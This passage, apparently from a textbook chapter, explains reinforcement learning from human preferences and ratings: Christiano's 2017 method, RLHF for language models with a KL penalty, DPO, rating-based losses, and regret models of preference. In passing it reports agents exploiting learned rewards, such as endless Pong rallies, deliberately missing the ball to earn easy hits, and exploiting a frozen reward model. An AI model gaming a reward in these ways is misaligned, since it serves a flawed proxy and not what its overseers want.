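A neural network trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons can memorise them without learning anything general. To check for this, Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the data, and they simplified the network whenever it did much better on the comparisons it had trained on than on those held back. They also trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and gave the agent the average of their normalised outputs.

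The rewards need normalising because comparisons determine neither their zero point nor their unit. If the clips are the same length, adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes both sums equally, so the comparisons cannot reveal the shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on differences in reward and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure.

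That amount may greatly affect the agent's behavior. If the reward model added 2 to every step in the corridor, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the walk to the desk would earn about 14.2 and wandering forever would earn 20, so the robot would never deliver the parcel, just as with generous praise. Shifting the rewards to an average of zero reduces this danger. The problem hardly arose in the 2017 experiments because the agents could not end a run early.

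The program also uses the three reward models to choose which pairs of clips the labeller compares. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict which clip the labeller will prefer, and sends the labeller the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

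The rate of questions falls as training goes on. Clips from an untrained policy made up a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and 500 comparisons on Atari. The Atari rate then halved by step 5 million and fell to an eleventh of its starting value by step 50 million. This gives the agent a tolerable reward model early and still leaves some labels for the situations it reaches later. On Atari, the program also trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips of clumsy play would not outweigh the new ones.

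### Results with human and synthetic labels

Christiano and colleagues first tried tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure success. Other features of a task can still reveal its goal. For example, if a run ends when the robot falls over, the ending indicates that falling matters. The researchers therefore made all the robot runs equally long, stopped telling the Atari agents when they lost a life, and blacked out the score on the screen.

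Eight tasks used simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The experimenters also used a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

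Seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 human labels, they usually did about as well as with synthetic labels or slightly worse.

| Task | Human labels against synthetic labels | Explanation offered |
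|---|---|---|
| Ant | Much better | Labellers put standing upright first, which helped the robot learn to walk |
| Enduro (a racing game) | Better, and better than training on the real score | Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing a car |
| Qbert (a game of hopping between cubes) | Worse, with the first level never completed | Short clips of this game are confusing |

Every result with human labels comes from a single training run. The curves for synthetic labels and real rewards average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Runs of the same method can differ widely, and Christiano and colleagues report that learned rewards made training less stable, so any line of the table might be due to one good or bad run. One of the experimenters supplied the labels for two of the eight robot tasks.

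The robot tasks provide limited evidence about human judgement, because written instructions told the contractors what to value for each robot. For the hopper, they were to favour clips in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use height to decide between clips that were roughly tied. These instructions are close to a reward function in words. The results are still useful because they show that the learner can recover such a rule from a few hundred noisy answers.

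The method's main purpose is to teach behaviour that nobody has written a rule for. Members of the team taught the hopper to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them with about 1,300. There was no score to check, so the evidence is videos, and the people who labelled the clips had designed the algorithm. The backflip is still the most persuasive result in the paper, because it would be hard to write a formula for one.

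Costs had also fallen to a practical level. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari agent required $25 of computing and that 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They saw little point in reducing the number of labels much further when computing cost nearly as much.

### What happens when parts are removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the training with synthetic labels. The most important finding came from collecting all the labels at the start, so that the reward model learned only from clumsy early play. As the agent improved, it reached situations the labels didn't cover and maximised a reward that was only partly right. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Labelling had ended, so nobody had the chance to mark these rallies down. Christiano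 and colleagues conclude that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

Replacing clips with single frames made each answer much less informative on the robot tasks, the only ones where the researchers could test this. Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. The researchers also found that people need a moment to understand even a short clip, and that beyond a certain length the time per answer grows linearly with clip length. They aimed for the shortest clips in that linear range.

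They also tested comparisons against scores by giving the learner the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that the network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where the experimenters had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. These results are limited evidence against human ratings, because a program supplied the scores. In the team's experience building the system, people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, but this experiment didn't measure that.

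### Where the idea came from

The two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 wanted it for different reasons. Riad Akrour's group worked on robot swarms, where an expert can recognise good collective behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a reward for an individual robot. In their system, the robot performs a complete run, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way to choose which run to show next. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn how to get the underpowered car out of the valley and how to give a simulated cancer treatment.

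Their learner described a run by the share of time the robot spent in each kind of situation, and gave each kind a weight. This works for small problems, but not for a game played from pixels. The learner also used a different loss, which drops to zero once the better run leads by at least 1, according to *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). In the worked example above, where the lead was exactly 1, a vote for the first clip would have added nothing to this loss, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would still have widened the gap.

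In a study of cancer treatment, other researchers had assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, call the choice of such numbers largely arbitrary. In their theory, a person only orders trajectories and may leave some pairs unordered, for instance when one treatment is less toxic and the other shrinks the tumour more. Their learner ranked the actions available in each state and needed no reward function. The 2017 method uses a reward model that puts every clip on one scale, so it cannot represent clips as unordered, and the method discards pairs that a labeller cannot order.

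Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also in 2012. Their program showed an expert pairs of snippets, often only ten steps long, and searched for pairs on which two plausible policies would behave very differently. The expert was also a program, which chose the snippet closer to a target policy the experimenters had designed by hand. Both snippets had to start from the same state, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

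Christiano and colleagues dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state. If one clip opens with the ball flying towards an empty goal and the other with the agent in trouble, a labeller may reward the luck instead of the play. Wirth and colleagues wrote in the same year, 2017, that they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, and the results suggest that this was good enough, at least for simple games. They credit Akrour's group with the basic approach and Wilson's with the style of question. They estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort, because a clip takes seconds to judge.

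### Adding demonstrations

Labellers can only compare behaviour that the agent already produces. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. An untrained agent does none of this, so both clips in every pair show failure, and the labeller has little basis for preferring one.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to imitate a game tester, who had played between three and nine rounds of each game. The agent then improved on this imitation using up to 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of labelling. In some experiments the program also added comparisons automatically, by pairing a clip of the tester with an early clip of the agent and recording the tester's as the better one.

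The experiments covered nine games, six from the 2017 work and three chosen because they are hard to explore. Agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye with comparisons alone, but they did when demonstrations were added. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agents became better than the tester on Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but they hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester had played poorly.

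These experiments relied mostly on synthetic labels, but a few runs used human labellers, which allows a second comparison between the two. Human labellers beat the synthetic labeller only in BeamRider. They were about equal on Enduro and Qbert, so neither of the striking Atari results of 2017 recurred. The learning algorithm had also changed, which may explain the Enduro result. With synthetic labels and no demonstrations, the new algorithm scored about 1,600 points on Enduro and the old one scored none, so a helpful labeller had less room to improve the score.

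Human labellers did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 per cent of their answers were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The other problems arose because labellers rewarded what looked like good play instead of points. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the agent down for dying, which costs no points, and it became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so it could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. Rewarding progress in this way had seemed to help in Enduro a year earlier.

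Ibarz and colleagues also simplified the method by using a single reward model, because choosing questions by disagreement among several models slowed training and worked no better than choosing at random. But they confirmed that the method still needs new labels throughout training. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent found ways to exploit it in three of the nine games, a problem that a later section examines.

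### From clips to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied the method to a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They started from a version of GPT-2 that could already write fluent English. They wanted it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

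Much of the procedure carried over to text. People compared texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a policy-gradient algorithm trained the policy on the predicted reward. Because reading takes time, labellers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two. The reward model therefore set the probability of choosing a text to exp(r) for that text divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. The team again normalised the rewards.

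Labellers now saw complete answers instead of clips, and the reward model gave each answer one score without adding up predicted rewards over a series of steps. All four texts also answered the same prompt, which avoids the earlier problem of comparing clips that start from different situations. Only a labeller sees a terrible answer during training, so exploration carries very little risk compared with exploration by a robot beside a staircase.

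The policy also had something to lose. An Atari agent starts from nothing, but a language model starts with a command of English that training can destroy, because some string of gibberish may well earn a high predicted reward. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, ρ the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the value they used for news articles, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as at the start loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of text the reward model was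 trained on.

The style tasks needed little data. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, and 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Unlike in Pong, collecting all the labels at the start worked as well as collecting them throughout, plausibly because the trained model stayed close to the original and the reward model never had to score very unfamiliar text.

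The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96 to 4 on the Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers just checked for copying because it is quick. The researchers had trouble noticing this in time because they agreed with each other on the best of four texts only about 60 per cent of the time, and with the hired labellers less than half the time.

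As intended, the training produced text that these labellers would choose. The Atari games had a true score to check the result against, but a summary has none, so the only available test was to ask the same labellers again.

### How much present training still uses it

OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 turned the procedure into a standard recipe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its three stages: fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, and optimise the policy against the reward model with a KL penalty. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger models without this training. The reward-model formula in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) is still the one from 2017, applied to whole answers instead of clips.

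A popular shortcut removes the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r/β), so the ratio between a model's current and original probabilities for an answer implies a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts that implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In its experiments, this matched or beat the older procedure and was much simpler to run. But in its basic form the method learns only from comparisons already collected, because the model no longer writes new answers to be judged as it trains.

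But comparisons no longer dominate. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the change to 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central. In this kind of training, the reward depends on a check, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and for systems that act on a user's behalf. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who train on checkable tasks often skip preferences, which the paper describes as good for shaping a model's taste but poor for making it correct.

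Taste still matters in a product that people talk to, because no test suite can measure whether an explanation is clear or a refusal polite. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that preference data is hard to replace because it is so rich. Companies that use it rarely stop after one round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production systems in which developers keep updating the comparisons and the reward model, a practice that the Pong rallies also support.

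Other work reuses old judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, includes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback that needed no new labels. A ready-made Bradley-Terry reward model scores every answer, and the prompts come from a well-known set of human comparisons, whose verdicts are not used in the training. The developers warn that the scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better answer, and they subtract a penalty for length. This approach is cheap and easy to reproduce, but nobody is watching for behaviour that earns a high score without being what people wanted, as the endless rally did.

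## Learning from ratings of single trajectories

A comparison can show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good. If both clips show the delivery robot rolling away from the desk, a labeller comparing them can only pick the less bad one or call a tie. A labeller who rates each clip on its own can say that both are bad.

### What a rating adds and what it costs

A rater watches one clip per answer instead of two, and the answer can carry more information. A choice among five grades conveys up to 2.3 bits, while a comparison conveys at most one. Ratings also let any clip be compared with any other. If a person grades ten clips of the delivery robot and calls five bad, three neutral and two good, those ten answers order 31 of the 45 possible pairs, whereas ten comparisons directly order only ten.

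A rating conveys this much information only if the rater uses all the grades. Early in training, almost every clip is bad. If nine clips in ten are rated "bad" on a two-grade scale, a rating conveys less than half a bit on average. Grades also treat two "good" clips as equal even if one is clearly better.

The rater's standards also have to stay the same, but the dog study showed that they shift depending on what the rater has already seen. Standards differ between raters too, so a strict rater and a lenient one can agree on every comparison and still grade every clip differently. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists drifting biases and habitually generous or cautious scoring as problems that comparisons avoid.

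Adding categories to a rating scale helps only up to a point. *What Is Missing* (2026), a paper on rating the output of language models, cites psychological studies in which scales stopped improving at seven categories and people's repeated ratings became less consistent beyond ten.

### From a grade to a reward

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) adapted the 2017 method to ratings by changing how the program relates R̂, the sum of a clip's predicted rewards, to the person's answer.

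1. It rescales the sums so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: R̃ = (R̂ − min) / (max − min).
2. It sorts the clips by R̃ and sets boundaries between the grades, so that each grade's range holds as many clips as the person gave that grade. If a strict rater calls half the clips bad, the "bad" range holds half of them.
3. It calculates the probability that the person gives grade i, whose range runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁:

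Q(i) = exp(−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R̃ − Bⱼ)(R̃ − Bⱼ₊₁))

4. It adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is −ln Q for the grade the person gave, summed over all clips. This is the same cross-entropy loss as for comparisons, with more possible answers.

The product of the two brackets is negative only when R̃ lies between the two boundaries, so the grade whose range contains R̃ gets the highest probability. The number k sets how sharply the model separates the grades.

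Suppose the boundaries for the ten clips above fall at 0.4 and 0.7. The predicted sums run from −2 to 8, so the clip with a sum of 4 has an R̃ of 0.6. With k = 30, a value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, the grades are as follows.

| Grade | Range | Probability | Loss if the person gives it | Effect on the clip's predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | 0.01 | 4.37 | Strong push down |
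| Neutral | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 | Slight push down, towards the middle of the range |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | 0.14 | 1.97 | Push up |

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, tested five values of k between 0.1 and 10 on three simulated robots, with two grades and with six. Setting k to 1 gave the best average in four of the six cases. With k = 1, the clip in the table would get a probability of about one third for each grade, so the model would hardly distinguish between the grades, although "good" would still push the prediction up and "bad" would push it down.

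The rescaling loses some of the absolute information that ratings were supposed to add, because the clip with the highest predicted sum always gets a 1, even if the person called every clip bad. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, make more use of the absolute level. Their program also pushes the policy away from the behaviour in low-rated clips, and pushes harder the lower the grade. On a four-grade scale, it pushes away from all but the "very good" clips, though only gently from the "good" ones. Wu, White and colleagues report that this can beat the original method on simulated control tasks.

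### Tests with programs and people

White and colleagues first had a program grade clips by their true reward, with ten training runs per setting. On a simulated walker with 1,000 labels, performance improved as they added grades to the scale, and scales of five or six grades beat learning from comparisons. On a four-legged robot with 2,000 labels, scales of two or three grades beat comparisons, but performance fell as they added more. They suspect that spacing the grade boundaries evenly caused the drop. Rose and colleagues blame having too few clips with high grades, since people usually rate clips early in training, when the agent produces few good ones.

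One of the researchers graded clips of a running robot called Cheetah on scales with two to eight grades. Scales of three to seven grades worked better than scales of two or eight. This result agrees with the psychological research, but it comes from one rater and three runs per scale.

The main experiment had 20 participants who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a swimming robot, and six taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The rating scale had only two grades, so the experiment cannot show whether finer scales help ordinary users.

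Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, though the agent trained on one participant's ratings did very poorly on Cheetah. When White and colleagues looked at only the top three participants for each task, ratings were consistently ahead, but picking the best results afterwards makes this weak evidence.

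Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, yet they liked the two methods equally. They had seen examples of desired and undesired behaviour beforehand, which may have made rating easier by giving everyone a similar scale.

### Learning from the order of the grades

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that White and colleagues' loss pulls all clips with the same grade towards the middle of that grade's range. This is true only of the intermediate grades. For the top grade, the probability in the formula keeps rising up to the end of the scale, so the loss pushes every "good" clip towards 1. The objection still holds, because in both cases the loss tends to reduce differences between clips of the same grade.

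Their method, R4, uses only the order of the grades. It draws one trajectory from each grade, ranks these by predicted return, starting at 0 for the lowest, and compares the ranks with the grades:

loss = (1/n) Σ (rank − grade)²

Suppose a bad, a neutral and a good trajectory have predicted returns of 3, 1 and 5. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while their grades are 0, 1 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Once the neutral trajectory's prediction exceeds the bad one's, the loss drops to zero, regardless of the gaps between predictions. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for learning. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually with the predictions.

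R4 needs no boundaries or k. The number of grades can change during training, so a rater who sees a clip worse than any earlier one can add a lower grade.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss under their method, R4, are exactly those that rank every higher-graded trajectory above every lower-graded one. By contrast, White and colleagues' loss can exclude the reward function the rater has in mind. But R4 learns nothing about the order of trajectories within a grade, and it ignores the absolute level of the ratings, in effect using them as a quick way to collect comparisons.

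Random errors in the grades do little harm, because the loss pulls each rank towards the average grade such a trajectory would get. On a balancing task, R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of the grades off by one as White and colleagues' method did with 10 per cent. Averaging doesn't help if raters regularly grade worse behaviour higher.

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 against White and colleagues' method and three newer methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). A program supplied all the answers, and each figure below is the average final score of five runs.

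| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

Most of these gaps are large, but the statistics are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four comparison methods on three tasks. In their detailed results, R4's lead in learning speed meets their own threshold against all four only on the humanoid. On the walking task, R4's lead over the best comparison method is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

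The program was also an unusually good rater. It made no mistakes, and early in training it sorted the walking clips into 16 grades, so each answer could convey up to four bits. But every method got the same number of answers, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips.

Eight people then rated recorded clips, and the researchers trained agents on 100 ratings per person and task. The participants could choose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 grades, averaging a little over six. On the hopper, R4 scored 1,410 and White and colleagues' method scored 724. On a reaching task, where scores closer to zero are better, R4 scored −28 and the other method −45. This is good evidence that R4 makes better use of human ratings than White and colleagues' method. The participants made no comparisons, so the results don't show whether ratings work better than comparisons.

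### Scores that are only roughly right

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), Liu, Wu and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 10 for each complete run. Their program, like Ji and Chen's, trains a reward model on pairs of scores, and 300 scores form up to 44,850 pairs.

A person who gives one run a 7 and another a 6.5 may not really mean that the first is better. The program therefore trusts a pair less when the scores are close. Normally the label for the better run would be 1, but for scores s₁ and s₂ the program uses

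label = 1 − α/2, with α = 1 / (|s₁ − s₂| + 2)²

A gap of five points gives a label of 0.99, and a gap of half a point gives 0.92. With this formula the label never falls below 0.875, although Liu and colleagues describe it as approaching 0.5 for similar scores, so even a doubtful pair gets a confident label. In tests with moderate random errors, the adjustment beat both unadjusted labels and a fixed correction on two tasks. With larger errors, it helped on only one of them.

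When a program gave the scores, the method matched or beat PEBBLE on four tasks, although PEBBLE got more than three times as many answers. The total footage was similar, however, because each score covered 300 steps and each comparison covered two clips of 50. In a small trial with people, about 300 scores were enough to teach a robot arm to press a button. Users saw four earlier runs with their scores for reference and could correct old scores. This should limit drift, but it also means that scoring a run involves some comparison.

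### Saying how much better

A graded preference keeps the two clips side by side and asks how strongly the person prefers one of them. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, used a slider that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. They assume that its position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end:

slider = (reward of P − reward of Q) / (α · largest possible difference)

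The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily a person moves the slider to its extremes. If the largest possible difference is 10, a difference of 2 puts the slider at 0.2 for someone with α = 1 and at 0.4 for someone with α = 0.5. The learner estimates α along with the reward, which accounts for one way raters differ.

In a driving simulation, 20 slider answers recovered the simulated users' reward weights better than 20 choices between "left", "right" and "about equal". The similarity between the learned and true weights, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choices. Wilde and colleagues then asked 32 people, in two experiments, to teach a robot arm to serve a drink. The slider led to better predictions of people's answers to new slider questions. But the participants did not like the resulting robot behaviour significantly better, and found the slider slightly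 harder to use than the simple choice.

*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) uses graded preferences in the 2017 method, whose loss needs no change to accept them. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two predicted sums widens, whereas with a label of 0.75 it is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Graded labels led to higher scores than fixed ones on four of five simulated robots and made little difference on the fifth.

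A program set these labels according to how good the winning clip is, regardless of the other clip, so they don't measure how much better the winner is. When two excellent clips are almost equal, the winner still gets a label close to 1, and the slightly better of two poor clips gets a label just above 0.5. The experiment therefore tested a comparison combined with a rating of the winner, and the gains may come from the rating.

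### Success or failure

The coarsest rating labels a whole run as a success or a failure. It suits robot tasks such as pressing a button, where anyone can see whether the robot succeeded, and it leaves little room for raters' standards to change over time. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that learned a reward from demonstrations labelled this way. The pass-or-fail checks used to train reasoning models give the same kind of signal, but a program does the checking.

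A success label carries very little information when one outcome is rare. For a robot that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it conveys about 0.08 bits on average, and the learner still has to work out which of several hundred steps determined the outcome. The label is also the same for every success. Liu and colleagues trained an arm to press a button with either the tip or the side of its gripper, depending on which of two simulated teachers gave the scores. Success labels could not have taught that difference, because the button goes down either way.

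### Are comparisons easier and more consistent?

Christiano and colleagues had only their own experience as evidence that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had already compared the two methods in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven online tasks with 100 participants each. Some participants estimated a number for every item, such as a person's age, while others saw the items in pairs and said which number was larger. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted disagreements between participants instead.

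The comparing group finished sooner in every task, but it had only half as many questions to answer, so the last two columns show the median time divided by the number of answers.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 8 | 7 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
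| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 11 | 9 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |

Comparing was more accurate in all seven tasks. The advantage was large for distances, areas and pitch, where most people have no reliable sense of the unit, and small for taglines. Comparing was clearly quicker per answer only for distances and spelling mistakes, and it was slower for taglines.

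Comparisons can contain fewer errors per answer and still give a worse final estimate, because a score carries more information than a comparison. When Shah, Parekh and colleagues combined the answers of five people, comparisons gave much better estimates of the distances, but scores were marginally better for the spelling mistakes. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

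Judging translations is closer to what labellers of language models do. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports how consistently people judged machine translations, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the same person judged the same material again, agreement was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for ratings on a five-point scale. Agreement between different people was about the same for both methods, and agreement on ratings improved markedly once the researchers corrected for each person's strictness.

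For short robot clips, however, the evidence suggests that rating takes less effort than comparing. White and colleagues' participants took about 1.6 times as long to compare two clips as to rate one, and more than twice as long for Cheetah, where the two clips often looked nearly the same. None of the robot studies checked whether people would give the same answer twice, so the quicker ratings may not be more consistent.

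There is therefore good evidence that comparisons are more consistent than ratings for estimating quantities and judging translations, but whether they are easier depends on the task. Ratings work best when people can tell good from bad at a glance, and comparisons work best when the differences are small. White and colleagues suggest using ratings early in training to give the agent a general direction, then comparisons to refine behaviour that a rater would already call good.

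## What a preference reveals about the goal

Whether a person compares clips or grades them, the learner receives only the answers. To infer the goal from the answers, it needs an assumption about how people judge, which researchers call a preference model. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong too, and more answers will not correct it, because the learner applies the same assumption to them.

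Most of the methods so far assume that people add up the rewards within a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argued that people also consider where a clip is heading. The group includes Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER.

### Two clips that cost the same

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for every step, and the run ends when it reaches the desk at position 5. One clip shows it rolling from position 2 to position 4, and another shows it rolling from 3 to 1. The rewards in each clip sum to −2. This sum, R, is called the clip's partial return because it leaves out whatever happens after the clip. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, which is zero here, so it predicts people will choose each clip half the time. But most people would presumably choose the clip in which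 the robot approaches the desk.

Knox and colleagues replace partial return with regret, which measures how much worse the robot did than it could have done:

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end))

Here V\* is the value of a position for a robot that behaves perfectly from then on. In this example it is minus the number of steps to the desk.

| Clip | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
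|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 to 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Position 3 to 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

The clip with less regret is the more likely choice:

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

With a gap of 4, the formula predicts that 98 per cent of answers will favour the first clip. Because regret accounts for the starting position, a clip gets no credit for starting close to the desk.

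When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues instead compute regret by adding up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of the clip, which gives the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. Buying a winning lottery ticket then has the same regret as buying a losing one, because the decision was the same. COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the agent's current behaviour, whereas regret is measured against the best possible behaviour.

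The choice of model matters a great deal just before an accident. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet lost any points, and another that has lost points for a scrape but escaped the wall. Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, while regret favours the one that escaped. But regret assumes that the rater can recognise the best available behaviour, which is less likely when the rater knows little about the task.

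### What unlimited answers could reveal

Knox and colleagues also examined what a learner could infer if people followed one of these models exactly and answered every possible question infinitely often. They call a preference model identifiable if those answers always determine which policies are best.

They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, and no clip can have less. The clips at the top of the ranking therefore show the best actions in every state. Partial return can fail in at least three situations:

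- **Raters make no mistakes.** Suppose a safe option earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. Perfect raters put winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Some inconsistency would help, because people disagree with themselves more often when two clips are close, and this shows how large the gaps are.
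- **Runs can end at different times.** Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves comparisons of partial return unchanged, but it can stop the robot from ever delivering its parcel. Under the regret model, such a change alters which clips are optimal, so the answers reveal it.
- **Clips last only one step.** The discount factor then has no effect on the sum, so the answers contain no information about how much the future should count.

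The theorem applies to raters who follow the regret model perfectly, so its practical value depends on how people really judge.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues had people judge a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. It lost 1 point per step on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. Coins added a point and roadblocks took one away.

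Participants recruited online learned these values as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to assigning a probability of about 57 per cent to the answer people chose, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54 per cent, so even regret leaves much of what people did unexplained.

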